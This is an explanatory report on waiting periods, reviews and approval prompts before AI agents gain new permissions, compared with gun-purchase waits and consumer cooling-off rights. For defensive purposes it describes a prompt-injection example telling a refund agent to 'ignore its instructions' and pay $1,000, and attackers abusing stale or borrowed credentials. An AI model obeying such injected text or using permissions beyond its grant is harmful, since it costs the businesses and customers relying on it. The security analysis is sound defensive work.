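# Waiting periods and review steps before AI systems are given more tools, permissions or reach

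## What is being slowed down, and the kinds of friction

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems tend to gain powers in steps. A company may let one read its records before letting it change them, or try it on a few hundred customers before opening it to everyone. Some organisations require a delay or review before such steps, hoping that more time or a second opinion will reduce harm. Whether that works depends on what happens to the step. It may never happen, it may happen later but unchanged, or people may find a way round the delay. In this report, an *expansion* is any step that lets an AI system do more, and *friction* is the time, effort or procedure that someone deliberately places between wanting an expansion and getting it.

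### A customer-service agent and its refunds

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and tells them when a parcel should arrive, but cannot move money. The support team is tired of passing every complaint about a broken product to a colleague, so it asks that the agent also be allowed to issue refunds. This is an ordinary case. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for software teams, includes sample code for an order agent with one tool for tracking an order and another for starting a refund.

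An *agent* here is software built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can write, answer questions and produce computer code. There is no agreed definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator, but agents usually plan and act with some independence, over several steps, toward a goal that a user sets. A *tool* is a function through which the model reaches other software, such as one that queries a database or makes a payment. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a *permission* as an operation paired with the resource on which the agent may perform it. The retailer's agent has "read" on "orders", and the team wants to add "create" on "refunds". A *grant* is the decision to give an agent permissions, and a *credential*,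 such as a password or access token, lets the agent use them.

An agent may have a tool but lack permission to use it, or the reverse. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) separates what an agent is able to invoke from what it may do. The agent's software might include the refund tool while the payment system rejects its calls. Permission without the tool is more worrying. If the retailer set the agent up with a support worker's login, that login may already allow refunds, and only the tool is missing. Parkinson and colleagues give an example from programming. An assistant connected to the code-hosting site GitHub through one common type of token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every project its user can reach. Summarising the open issues of a single project takes only two read-only tools. A reviewer who looks only at new requests would never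 see the other tools the assistant can already use.

Issuing refunds calls for more caution than giving delivery dates, because the retailer can apologise for a wrong date but may not get back the money from a wrong refund. IMDA lists reading versus writing and the ease of undoing an action among the factors that determine how bad a failure would be. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) class drafting an email as reversible and sending it to an outsider as irreversible, and they ask for stricter controls on irreversible actions. Refunds fall somewhere between the two, since the retailer can ask for the money back and some customers will return it.

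The agent may make a mistake. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* gives the example of an agent offering a refund it should not. An attacker may also try to manipulate the agent, since anyone can write to a customer-service agent. The guide's sample attack is a message telling the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender. An agent that can only look up orders cannot issue that refund.

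The risk of a permission depends on what the agent already holds. Parkinson and colleagues propose a pricing scheme that reflects this, in which an agent spends a limited budget on extra permissions. They adopt a rule that no agent may combine, in one session, untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that changes things or sends data out. If φ is the share of those three properties that the session would have, the price of further authority is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ). One property gives a multiplier of 1.5 and two give 3. With all three, the multiplier goes to infinity and the system refuses the request. The retailer's agent reads strangers' messages and customers' order records, so it has two of the properties, and permission to issue refunds would add the third. (If its replies to customers count as a channel for sending data out, it already has all three without refunds.) The same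 refund permission would have a much lower price for an agent that never sees customers' messages.

### Four kinds of expansion

The refund request is for a new tool and the permission that goes with it. Other expansions keep the same tools but raise a limit, extend the system to more people, or have a model work on its own successor. All of these differ in who asks (the *requester*), who can refuse (the *approver*) and who bears the consequences if things go wrong. The table gives a typical case of each, though organisations divide the roles differently.

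| Expansion | Example | Requester | Approver | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | The agent gains a refund function | Support team | Product owner, with security staff | The retailer, and customers whom the agent wrongly refuses |
| Wider permission | The refund limit rises from $50 to $500 | Support team | Owner of the payment system | The retailer, on a larger scale |
| Larger deployment | A trial in one city becomes a national service | Product or sales managers | Senior managers | Customers who had no part in the trial |
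| Use in building the next model | A model writes code or training data for its successor | Research team at an AI developer | Managers or a safety committee at the same developer | Later users, and possibly the public |

IMDA suggests a similar division of labour inside a company, in which leaders decide which uses and what data access to permit, product teams plan phased releases, and security staff set the baseline protections. It adds a rule of thumb that people should not be able to give an agent more power than they have themselves. For example, a support worker who may refund up to $100 could not authorise an agent to refund $500.

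It is easy to overlook that a larger deployment is an expansion, because the agent itself doesn't change. Suppose the agent makes one bad refund in every thousand conversations. At 50 conversations a day, the retailer sees a bad refund about every three weeks, and staff can follow up each one. At 50,000 conversations a day, there are 50 bad refunds a day. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends increasing access and autonomy in phases for this sort of reason, using continuing evaluation to decide when to expand and when to pull back.

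Unlike the retailer, developers of *frontier models* (those at or near the highest capability anyone has reached) can let a model help build other models. Such a developer can use a new model for its own staff's work before any customer sees it, which is called *internal deployment*. Some of that work may be research on the next model. If each new model helps build the one after it, the result is *recursive self-improvement*. The requester and approver work for the same company here, and a fault in the model could pass into its successor before anyone outside has had a chance to notice it. Anthropic adds friction at this point with a 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next.

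### Where friction sits between request and revocation

Someone requests an expansion of an agent's tools, permissions or reach, someone grants it, the agent uses it, and someone may later revoke it. Friction can occur at any of these stages, and the stage affects what it can do.

A *waiting period* sits between the request and the grant. It is a fixed minimum time: the support team files its request on the first of the month, and the agent cannot issue refunds before the fifteenth. Nobody has to judge anything for the wait to run, and a wait on its own refuses nobody. (For a new model the clock may start at the end of training, with no request at all.)

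In a *review step*, a person, a committee or an automated checker examines a request before it is granted and can refuse or change it, for example by allowing refunds only up to $50. The time this takes depends on the reviewer's workload and may be close to nothing. Some companies scale the effort to the stakes. IMDA reports that at the drug company MSD, agents with little freedom go through a light process, those in the middle go through an impact assessment, and the most independent face a review of how they fit into the company's systems. Dayos, an automation company, scored every type of internal IT ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a human could realistically check each step. Its agent closes 60 per cent of tickets without an engineer and proposes fixes for another 30 per cent, which an engineer signs off. It does not handle the remaining 10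 per cent, which include changes to permissions.

An *approval prompt* is a message asking a user to allow or refuse one action. It appears after the permission has been granted, when the agent is about to act. The refund agent would have its permission, but a dialogue box would appear before each payment. Advice differs on how often to ask. OpenAI tells developers who connect agents to outside tools to keep approvals on for every operation, including reads, while one arrangement that IMDA describes reserves them for critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. In its general guide, OpenAI suggests human oversight of large refunds until confidence in the agent has grown. Switching the prompts off is also an expansion, because the agent can then do alone what used to require a person's consent, even though its list of permissions stays the same.

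The last kind of friction is a *right to reverse*. The retailer lets the agent start issuing refunds at once but keeps the power to withdraw the permission, or to cancel individual refunds, within a set time. Consumer law has a similar *cooling-off right*, which lets a buyer cancel within a set time after agreeing to a purchase. A right to reverse relies on the damage being repairable, because the expansion goes ahead in the meantime and withdrawing the permission doesn't recover refunds already paid.

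Even stopping the next one can be hard. Zhou and Zhang point out that a second agent, given part of the job by the first, can carry on after the first changes its plan, and that a message may still be waiting in a queue when its approval no longer holds. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical support agent that checks its permissions only at start-up and then relies on the stored answer. An attacker who takes over a scheduling add-on uses those stale permissions to reach account functions, and then the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

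One remedy is to make permissions expire automatically. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points to Unix, which lets an ordinary user borrow an administrator's powers for a particular task without keeping them. Parkinson and colleagues propose *leases*, grants of extra authority that expire after a set time unless the agent renews them. If an agent keeps needing the same extra permission, its owner can make that permission permanent. Silverlock's design in *The Agent Access Model*, published by the network company Cloudflare, is stricter. An agent gets its permissions for one task, and they expire when the task ends. The system can propose wider permissions based on past runs, but a human owner must approve them, and they apply only to future tasks. In the refund case, an agent could not gain a higher limit during a conversation with an angry customer, whatever the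 customer wrote.

All of this friction has drawbacks, and organisations remove it for understandable reasons. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and an attacker later uses that access to approve payments. Too much friction also does harm. Behavioural economists use the word *sludge* for friction that keeps people from something worth having, such as a benefit, a refund or a cancellation. A two-week wait is a safeguard when it stops an unsafe refund tool, but may be sludge when it delays a well-tested one. Evidence on whom sludge turns away is relevant in both cases.

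### Prevented, postponed or rerouted

If the retailer adopts a 14-day wait, the refund request can end in three ways. The expansion is *prevented* if the agent never gets the power to issue refunds. It is *postponed* if the agent gets exactly the same power two weeks later. It is *rerouted* if the agent gets the power through a channel the rule does not cover, such as a personal login lent by an impatient employee. The result can also be mixed. A reviewer who cuts the limit from $500 to $50 prevents part of the expansion and lets the rest through.

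An organisation can most easily count the requests it delayed, but it can't distinguish these outcomes from that count alone. In an invented example, a large retail group has many business units, each of which might want a refund agent. The group draws lots to choose half of the units to face a two-week wait. Six months later, 90 agents in the half without the wait can issue refunds. In the half with the wait, the log lists 80 delayed requests, of which 60 went through after the wait and 20 were withdrawn by the teams. Ten more units heard about the wait and never asked. A search of the payment records also finds 15 agents in this half issuing refunds through borrowed staff logins, which nobody in the other half had any reason to try.

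The half with the wait has 75 refund agents, counting every route, compared with 90 in the half without it. So the wait prevented about 15 expansions, postponed 60 and rerouted 15. It kept 30 expansions off the official route, but half of those happened anyway, so the *leakage* is 50 per cent. A manager who reported "80 risky expansions held back" would overstate the number prevented by a factor of more than five, and the log alone would not reveal the error. Silverlock warns that repeated denials in a log also prove little by themselves, since an attacker can keep attempting a forbidden action until it looks routine.

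The comparison works because it tracks units that might want the expansion, including those that never asked for it. It also counts refund agents however they were obtained, and it runs well past the end of the wait. A count on the tenth day would have found no official refund agents in the delayed half, making postponement look like prevention. Comparing the same units before and after the rule would be weaker, because demand for agents may be rising for other reasons. Where random assignment isn't possible, researchers can compare places that adopted a rule with similar places that did not over the same years, as they have done with waiting periods for gun purchases.

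Even a good count of expansions does not measure harm. The 15 agents using borrowed staff logins may be more dangerous than the 60 that waited, because a staff login may have no special refund limit and the records will show the agent's actions under an employee's name.

A delay could reduce risk in several ways. An impulse may fade before the wait ends, or a buyer may learn something and change their mind. Having to wait may deter people from asking at all. Testing may reveal a fault while there is still time to fix it, or a reviewer may refuse the request. A wait may also slow the feedback loop where models help to build their successors.

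## Waiting for an impulse to pass: gun-purchase waiting periods

Several American states make gun buyers wait some days before they can take the gun home. The hope is that a person who wanted it for suicide or murder will change their mind during the wait. States have adopted and repealed such waits at different times over half a century, which has let researchers compare death rates with and without them.

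In January 2024, six states and the District of Columbia required a waiting period for all firearm purchases, and four more states required one for certain types, such as handguns, according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*. The waits ranged from 3 to 14 days. Some other states have no set wait but require a permit that takes time to get.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether these laws are constitutional. One held in 2025 that New Mexico's seven-day wait probably violates the right to bear arms, while another let Maine's 72-hour wait stand in April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Law Week April 2026 Circuit Split Review*, 2026). The Supreme Court declined in October to hear the challenge to the Maine law, so the disagreement remains (Andrews, *Supreme Court won't hear challenge to Maine's 72-hour waiting period*, 2026).

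Suppose a man tries to buy a handgun on the night of a violent quarrel with his brother. A three-day wait may save the brother's life if the man has calmed down by the third day. It won't help if he has been planning the killing for a month, if he is still furious on the fourth day, or if he already has a pistol in a drawer. So an impulse-based wait depends on three conditions:

1. The dangerous intention is brief.
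2. The wait lasts longer than the intention.
3. The person has no substitute at hand in the meantime, such as another gun, another seller or another method.

There is decent evidence that some violent intentions are brief. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, cite a finding that domestic violence rises by 10 per cent after the local football team loses a game it was expected to win. They also suggest two ways a wait could help besides giving people time to calm down. The chance to attack a particular person may pass before the gun arrives, or someone with a short-lived bad motive may not bother to order a gun at all.

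### Deaths before and after states adopted a wait

Luca and colleagues collected every change in state handgun waits from 1970 to 2014. Forty-four states, counting the District of Columbia, had a wait for at least part of that time. The researchers used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a state that adopts a law with the change over the same years in states that do not. In a made-up example, gun homicides fall from 6 to 5 per 100,000 people in a state that adopts a wait, and from 6 to 5.8 elsewhere. The estimated effect of the wait is a fall of 0.8 per 100,000, assuming that both rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

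With many states and many years, the comparison becomes a regression:

ln(death rate) = state effect + year effect + β × wait + γ × background check + controls + error

The state effect accounts for lasting differences in violence between states, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect every state equally. The controls include income, poverty, alcohol consumption and population age. "Wait" is 1 in the years when a state has a mandatory delay and 0 otherwise, so β measures what changes when a wait begins or ends.

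For gun homicides, Luca and colleagues estimated β at −0.186. Because the outcome is a logarithm, the death rate is multiplied by e to the power −0.186, or about 0.83, a fall of 17 per cent. The standard error is 0.071, so the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 5 to about 28 per cent. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11 per cent, depending on the controls. In an average state, that would be about 36 fewer gun homicides and 22 to 35 fewer gun suicides a year.

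Violence could already have been falling in the states that adopted waiting periods, so Luca and colleagues estimated effects year by year. They found no clear drop until a waiting period began. When they also let each state follow its own straight-line trend and included the full set of controls, the fall in gun homicides shrank to about 12 per cent but remained statistically significant. The fall in gun suicides shrank to about 1 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero, while suicides by other means rose by about 5 per cent.

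That is a serious weakness in the suicide result, but it may not invalidate it, because a trend line can absorb part of a real effect that builds up slowly. The homicide result also has a weakness, which is that it relies on large states such as Pennsylvania and Florida. The estimated effects were smaller when the researchers gave every state equal weight.

### Two readings of the Brady Act

States may pass their own laws in response to crime trends. The Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act offers a better test because Congress imposed it on many states at once. From February 1994, it required a background check on anyone buying a handgun from a licensed dealer, and a five-day wait to give local police time to do the check. In November 1998, an instant check replaced the wait, and many states dropped their waiting periods.

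Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook published the first well-known study of the Act in 2000, comparing states that had to follow the new rules with states whose own laws were already strict enough to exempt them. They found no clear difference in homicide. But gun suicides fell among people aged 55 and over, and fell further in states that gained both a waiting period and a background check than in states that gained only a background check.

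Luca and colleagues re-examined the same years and argued that this comparison had put states in the wrong groups. Tennessee, for instance, counted as a state with a new wait, although it already had a fifteen-day wait. Idaho counted as having a wait throughout, but it switched to instant checks after about four months. Their classification differs for 16 states and leaves only 19 that gained a wait because of the Act. With these corrections, they estimated that the wait cut gun homicides by 17 per cent and gun suicides by 6 per cent.

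The corrections look right, because counting a state that already had a wait as newly affected would dilute any real effect. But all 19 states also gained background checks at the same time, and a check can save lives by refusing a buyer with a criminal record, regardless of any delay. To separate the effect of the wait from that of the check, the regression relies on eight states that gained checks without a new wait, and on a few that dropped the wait early but kept the check. Without an adjustment for checks, the estimated fall in gun homicides during the Brady years is about 10 per cent, and the margin of error includes zero.

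Two careful teams studied the same law over much the same period and disagreed about whether it reduced homicide, largely because they sorted the states differently. The 17 per cent figure may be correct, but it is sensitive to that choice, and so are the totals Luca and colleagues derived from it. They estimated that waiting periods prevent about 750 gun homicides a year in the 17 states that had them in 2014, and would prevent another 910 if every other state adopted one.

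### Suicide and homicide

Most later studies have found that waits reduce gun suicides, though their estimates differ. A 2018 study by Griffin Edwards and colleagues compared states with and without mandatory delays on handgun purchases and estimated a fall of 2 to 7 per cent, according to the literature summary in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026). Arnold and Priestley (2025) found a fall of about 5 per cent in gun suicides and 2 per cent in all suicides, according to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*. A study in the medical journal JAMA Network Open found a 13 per cent difference in gun suicides, according to *Gun Control Laws Linked To Lower Firearm Suicide Rates* (2026).

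Hadah and colleagues' own estimate is also at the high end. They followed American counties from 1959 to 2019 and found that adopting a waiting period cut gun suicides by 0.92 per 100,000 people, or 12 per cent. An earlier version of the work, Compta and Hadah (2025), estimated a fall of 0.5 per 100,000, which was not statistically significant.

Some of the newer paper's figures are hard to reconcile. The estimated fall among white people is 14.4 per 100,000. White people made up well over half the population throughout the period, so a fall of that size would lower the national rate by more than 7 per 100,000 unless suicides rose steeply among everyone else. The results for states that repealed their waits are odd too. Gun suicides rose by 4.5 per cent after repeal, but suicides by other means rose by 12.6 per cent. Repealing a law that only affects how fast people can get a gun has no obvious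 way of increasing suicides by other means, so something else was probably getting worse in those states at the same time.

Schell and colleagues (2024) give the strongest reason for caution in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*. They estimated the effects of six classes of gun law together, from the fifth year after each law began. Their central estimate for waiting periods was a 2 per cent fall in gun suicides, with a plausible range from a 9 per cent fall to a 6 per cent rise. For gun homicides it was a 1 per cent fall, with a range from a 13 per cent fall to a 14 per cent rise. The estimates of 17 per cent for homicides and 12 per cent for suicides both lie outside those ranges.

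The 17 per cent figure for homicide has less support from other research. Medical Xpress (2018) described research that found no consistent evidence of fewer homicides with waiting periods, and noted that people who commit mass shootings tend to plan for longer than other killers do. A plan that lasts for months is not the brief intention that a waiting period relies on.

Christoph Koenig and David Schindler studied gun sales as well as deaths. In late 2012, after a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, demand for guns surged across the country for about six months. Handgun sales rose less in states that delayed purchases than in states where buyers could take a handgun home at once. Homicide rates over those months were about 3 per cent lower in the states with delays. This figure covers only the surge, so it is narrower in scope than the 17 per cent figure.

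The sales result is more relevant to whether waits prevent actions or only postpone them. A one-week wait can push sales into the following week, but that delay alone can't explain a shortfall over six months. Some people who would have bought a handgun on the spot seem not to have bought one at all.

RAND, a research organisation that has reviewed gun studies for a decade, takes a middle view. The fifth edition of its review drew on 207 studies of 18 types of gun policy (RAND, 2026). *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that the review found "moderate" evidence that waits reduce gun suicides and total homicides, and "limited" evidence that they reduce all suicides and gun homicides. Moderate is one step below RAND's top rating. It is a little strange that the evidence is better for total homicides than for gun homicides, since a wait on guns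 should show up most clearly in gun deaths.

Waiting periods should have a clearer effect on suicide than on homicide. When someone buys a gun for suicide, the wait applies directly to the person at risk. Someone planning a killing can borrow a gun or get one illegally. Suicidal crises are also often short, whereas a feud or a criminal business may last for years.

Homicide is also harder to study than suicide. In Luca and colleagues' data, the gun homicide rate averaged 5.7 per 100,000 adults, with a standard deviation of 4.9, nearly as large as the average. The gun suicide rate averaged 10.2, with a standard deviation of 4.2. Drug markets and changes in policing can shift homicide rates sharply in one state but not in its neighbour, and in a regression such a shift may look like the effect of a law.

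Young people are usually thought to act more impulsively, so comparing age groups should help test whether impulse is the explanation. Hadah and colleagues report that Donohue, Cai and Ravi (2023) found the effect of handgun delays concentrated among younger people. But Ludwig and Cook found their effect among people aged 55 and over, and Hadah and colleagues' own largest effect, a 40 per cent fall, is in the same group. Perhaps young people act more on impulse while older people in a crisis are more likely to reach for a gun, but the studies don't settle the question.

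Another possible test is whether longer waits prevent more suicides, as they should, up to a point, if waits work by outlasting a crisis. Hadah and colleagues found that each extra day was associated with fewer gun suicides. However, *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries* reports that waits of 2 to 7 days are the most effective, which would suggest that most of the benefit comes early.

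### Other guns, other sellers and other means

A waiting period on new purchases doesn't stop someone in crisis from using a gun they already have at home. This gap is large, since RAND found that rates of household gun ownership account for 60 per cent of the variation in suicide rates between states.

This gap also makes the largest homicide estimate harder to believe. A wait can only affect killings in which the killer would otherwise have had a newly bought gun. For gun homicides to fall by 17 per cent, at least one in six would have to depend on a purchase that the wait delayed or prevented. That is possible, especially if waits lead some people never to buy a gun, but it would be a large effect for a delay of a few days.

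Private sales are another way to avoid the wait. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* explains that federal background-check rules cover licensed dealers, and that no federal rule governs sales between private individuals. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia extend checks to most private handgun sales. Elsewhere, a buyer in a hurry may be able to find a private seller who doesn't require a check. Even at a dealer, the check usually takes minutes, and the sale can go ahead if the check is still unfinished after three business days.

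Buyers can also travel to a state without a waiting period. Healthcare Economist's *Do Gun-Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (2025) describes a study in which Arnold and Priestley used changes in the laws over time and each county's distance from the nearest such state. The effect on gun suicides was largest in counties at least 50 miles away. We would expect this if some people nearer the border drove across it to avoid the wait, although the study measured deaths, not trips. The result is also some of the better evidence that waiting periods have an effect, because it is hard to see why distance would matter if they had none.

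The remaining possibility is that people who have to wait for a gun use another method instead. Luca and colleagues found no significant change in homicides without a gun, so would-be killers do not seem to have switched. Their results for suicide were less clear, and some versions of the analysis suggested partial switching. Arnold and Priestley's figures suggest rather little. Guns account for slightly more than half of American suicides, so a 5 per cent fall in gun suicides with no switching would reduce total suicides by about 2.7 per cent. Arnold and Priestley found a fall of about 2 per cent.

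Waiting periods would save some lives even if everyone who was kept from using a gun switched to another method. About 90 per cent of suicide attempts with a gun are fatal, compared with a little over half for the other methods that *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* lists for comparison. If 100 people who would have used a gun all used one of those methods, about 55 would die rather than 90. A wait may therefore help even when a substitute is available, as long as the substitute is less dangerous.

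Overall, a wait of a few days probably prevents some gun suicides, perhaps a few per cent. It may also prevent some homicides, but the size of that effect is very uncertain. These are useful results for a rule that works without refusing anyone a gun. But waiting periods suit this setting unusually well, because a suicidal crisis can pass in days and the law delays access to the most lethal means.

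### Rushed launches and planned ones

Some decisions about AI do look impulsive. Suppose a rival of the retailer with the customer-service agent announces that its own agent now issues refunds without human help. Two days later, the retailer's head of sales wants its agent to do the same nationwide within four days. A 14-day wait might well help, because in that time the rival's customers may start complaining about wrong refunds, or the head of sales may lose interest.

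The surge in gun sales after Newtown is probably the closest parallel in the firearm evidence. The shooting made many people want to buy a gun at the same time, and delays seem to have led some of them not to buy one. If companies react to a rival's release in a similar way, a waiting period could stop some launches altogether.

But competitive pressure doesn't pass the way anger does. The rival's agent will still be issuing refunds in two weeks, and the retailer may have lost customers to the rival by then. The head of sales may be calmer but want the launch even more. A wait long enough to outlast that pressure might have to continue until the rival's product failed, which may never happen.

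Most expansions are not impulsive. A support team may spend months planning a refund tool, so a 14-day wait has no impulse to outlast. The wait may not even delay the launch. Unlike a gun buyer, who can't apply two weeks before an unforeseen crisis, a product team that knows about the rule can file its request on the first day of development and complete the wait long before the tool is ready.

An impulsive decision by one tired person is a better match for the gun case. Suppose an engineer is working at eleven at night with a coding agent that keeps stopping to ask for permission. The engineer gives it administrator access to everything, just to get the job finished. By morning the job is done and the engineer no longer sees the need for that access. A rule that made such broad grants take effect the next day would prevent this one if the engineer had no quicker way to do the same thing,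 but often there is one. The engineer can start the agent under their own login, or the agent may already hold an access token with far more power than its task needs, just as a person subject to a waiting period may already have a gun at home.

The two cases also differ more basically in where the danger lies. In the gun case, it lies mainly in the buyer's state of mind. If a shop hands over the same pistol a week later to a buyer who has recovered, the wait may have saved a life even though the sale went through. With an AI agent, the danger usually lies in the system. If a stranger can trick the refund agent into paying out money on the first of the month, a stranger can still do so on the fifteenth, even if the head of sales has calmed down by then. Unless the system is changed in the meantime, postponing its expansion mostly just delays the harm.

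So for AI, a wait meant to let an impulse pass generally helps only if it leads someone to withdraw the request or ask for less. The main exception is when a person wants to use the AI system to hurt someone. An employee who has just been fired and wants an agent to delete the company's files is much like the angry brother, and a day's delay could matter a great deal.

None of the firearm studies measures how often people drop AI requests during a wait, so their percentages can't be applied to AI launches. A company could measure this by randomly assigning half of its teams a wait, as in the retail group's example, and recording when each request arrived and whether a rival had just released something similar. If impulses matter, the teams with the wait should end up with fewer expansions, and most of the difference should come from requests made within days of a rival's release. If both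 halves end up with the same number, the wait had no lasting effect on whether teams expanded.

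## Rights to change one's mind: consumer cooling-off periods

A waiting period for guns delays the sale, so a buyer who loses interest can back out by doing nothing. Consumer law more often lets the sale go ahead and gives the buyer a cooling-off right. The sale then stands unless the buyer cancels, which they can do without giving a reason.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lets buyers cancel door-to-door sales of more than $25. The seller must tell the buyer about this right, and the buyer then has three business days to cancel. The European Union gives buyers 14 days to cancel doorstep and online purchases. In 2018, the Hong Kong Consumer Council reviewed the laws of eight places and found cooling-off periods of 3 to 14 days.

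Lawmakers introduced cooling-off periods mainly to protect people from pushy salespeople. A shopper can walk out of a store, but someone with a salesman in the living room can't leave as easily and may sign just to get rid of him. Lawmakers hoped the buyer would reconsider once the salesman had left.

A wait before signing would have served the same purpose, and Congress nearly chose one for home loans. In 1968 the House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms three days before any loan secured on the borrower's home. House and Senate negotiators changed this to a right to cancel during the three days after the loan, so the borrower now had to act to get out of it. The negotiators' report gave no reason for the change, according to *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014).

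### How many buyers cancel

In 2010 Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses that they thought had to offer a right to cancel. Most were home-improvement contractors. Only 200 agreed to answer questions, and 155 of those gave their customers a written notice of the right. Thirty-five per cent said that no customer had ever cancelled within the three days, and another 29 per cent said that fewer than 1 per cent of customers did. Three per cent reported that a tenth or more of their customers cancelled.

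These are sellers' recollections, from the one business in nine that agreed to talk, and firms that rely on pressure may have been less willing to do so. But Sovern also describes two surveys from 1981 with similar results. In one, none of the more than 1,400 consumers questioned had used the right, although many had bought something at home, at a sales party or at work. In the other, 100 executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3 per cent of contracts within three days.

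Australians seem to cancel more often. For Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009), researchers interviewed 1,500 Victorians by telephone. In the previous two years, 43 per cent had bought something that came with a cooling-off right, and 8 per cent had used one. So nearly one in five of those buyers had cancelled at least once.

The Victorian and American figures conflict less than they seem to. In Victoria, a person who signed five contracts and cancelled one counts as a canceller, while Sovern asked what share of a single business's customers cancelled. The products also differ. Gas and electricity contracts made up 59 per cent of the Victorian cancellations, and these are unusually easy to cancel because the customer keeps the old supplier and has nothing to send back. One woman signed with a door-to-door seller, then cancelled after she rang her existing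 supplier and it beat the new offer.

Of the Victorians who cancelled, 53 per cent had found that the deal was no good to them or worse than one they could get elsewhere, and 35 per cent felt that the seller had misled them or described the product badly. Only 12 per cent mentioned sales pressure. Most of these people seem to have cancelled because they had learned something, whereas a waiting period for gun purchases relies on an impulse fading.

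### Why people keep deals they regret

About a quarter of Victorian buyers had second thoughts at some point, as did about half of those who had bought over the phone. When Consumer Affairs Victoria asked dissatisfied buyers why they hadn't cancelled, the most common answer, given by 23 per cent, was that the cooling-off period had already ended. Another 16 per cent hadn't thought of cancelling, and 9 per cent said it seemed too hard.

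Many of these rights give sellers good reason to delay delivery until the period is over, since they might have to take the goods back. In the 1981 consumer survey, 82 per cent of buyers received their goods only after the three days had passed. A buyer still waiting for a vacuum cleaner can reconsider the price or whether they need one, but can't test whether it works.

Many buyers don't know they can cancel. Although 85 per cent of Victorians had heard of cooling-off periods, a third of buyers did not know at the time of purchase that they had one. Even among used-car buyers who did know, only 34 per cent could say that it lasted three days.

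Sellers have little reason to tell customers about the right to cancel. About a third of the businesses in Sovern's survey never mentioned it aloud, and one explained that "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". Of the businesses that never mentioned it, 53 per cent said that no customer had ever cancelled, compared with 27 per cent of those that did mention it. Business size may explain part of that gap, since a contractor with a thousand customers is more likely to have had at least one cancellation than a contractor with thirty. Size is less likely to explain why sellers who mentioned the right were more than twice as likely to report that over 1 per cent of customers cancelled.

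One company in the Victorian study sold courses on getting rich. At free seminars, it offered the courses for $3,000 to $6,000, with a higher price for anyone who waited. It put any money-back guarantee in print that its own representative called hard to read. The one time the company promoted the guarantee, about 70 per cent of buyers asked for a refund.

Some people know about the right and regret the purchase but still keep it. Psychologists have several overlapping explanations, including *status quo bias* (people tend to leave things as they are) and the *endowment effect* (people value a thing more once they own it). In one experiment that Sovern describes, researchers randomly gave people either a coffee mug or a chocolate bar, then offered a swap. Eighty-nine per cent of the mug owners kept their mugs and 90 per cent of the others kept their chocolate. Those figures add up to 179,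 but they would add up to about 100 if ownership made no difference, because a group in which 60 per cent prefer mugs would contain 40 per cent who prefer chocolate.

People also like to be consistent, so someone who has just told a spouse that an encyclopedia is a good investment will be reluctant to send it back the next day. Salespeople use this by getting customers to fill in the order form themselves, which makes the decision feel more like the customer's own. Hoeppner notes in *The Unintended Consequence of Doorstep Consumer Protection* (2012) that some adopted this tactic specifically in response to cooling-off laws.

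Businesses also use cruder tactics to discourage cancellations. When clients of one Victorian dating agency tried to cancel, staff talked them through their concerns, and only about one in three went on to leave. Another agency charged people who seemed likely to change their minds a $1,000 joining fee that the refund rules didn't cover. Some used-car dealers got 30 to 40 per cent of buyers to waive their cooling-off right, usually by producing the form when the buyer arrived to collect the car. Some companies use similar obstacles to make subscriptions hard to cancel.

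### When the right helps to close the sale

A right to cancel can also make people more willing to sign. Debbie, a woman from Victoria, had a mortgage broker in her house for up to two hours and wanted him to leave. She asked whether there was a cooling-off period, and she signed because he said she had 48 hours. She used that right to cancel the next morning.

Hoeppner argues that many customers in this position will not cancel. A seller who knows that the customer can back out has an incentive to secure a commitment strong enough to last through the cooling-off period. Afterwards, the customer's attachment to the decision and the effort of cancelling reinforce each other. Hoeppner predicts that too many people will sign these contracts and too few will cancel them. Sovern cites related research in which consumers expected to have time to back out of a purchase but later felt they had none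 to spare.

Sellers disagree about whether the right brings in business. In Sovern's survey, 31 per cent thought it made buyers more willing to sign and 58 per cent thought it did not. When one Australian telecommunications company let its sales staff use the right as a selling point, 20 per cent of its customers cancelled. The rate fell to 5 per cent after the company told the staff to stop. Promoting the right therefore seems to have drawn in doubtful customers, but many of them cancelled, more than Hoeppner's argument would lead one to expect. The company's figures don't show how many others kept a contract they would otherwise have refused.

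### Deals that lapse unless the buyer confirms

Hoeppner proposes that if the buyer does nothing, the law should presume withdrawal instead of consent. Hoeppner models this on German law on minors, whose contracts generally depend on the consent of a legal representative. In a doorstep sale, the buyer would take the representative's role by deciding later whether to consent.

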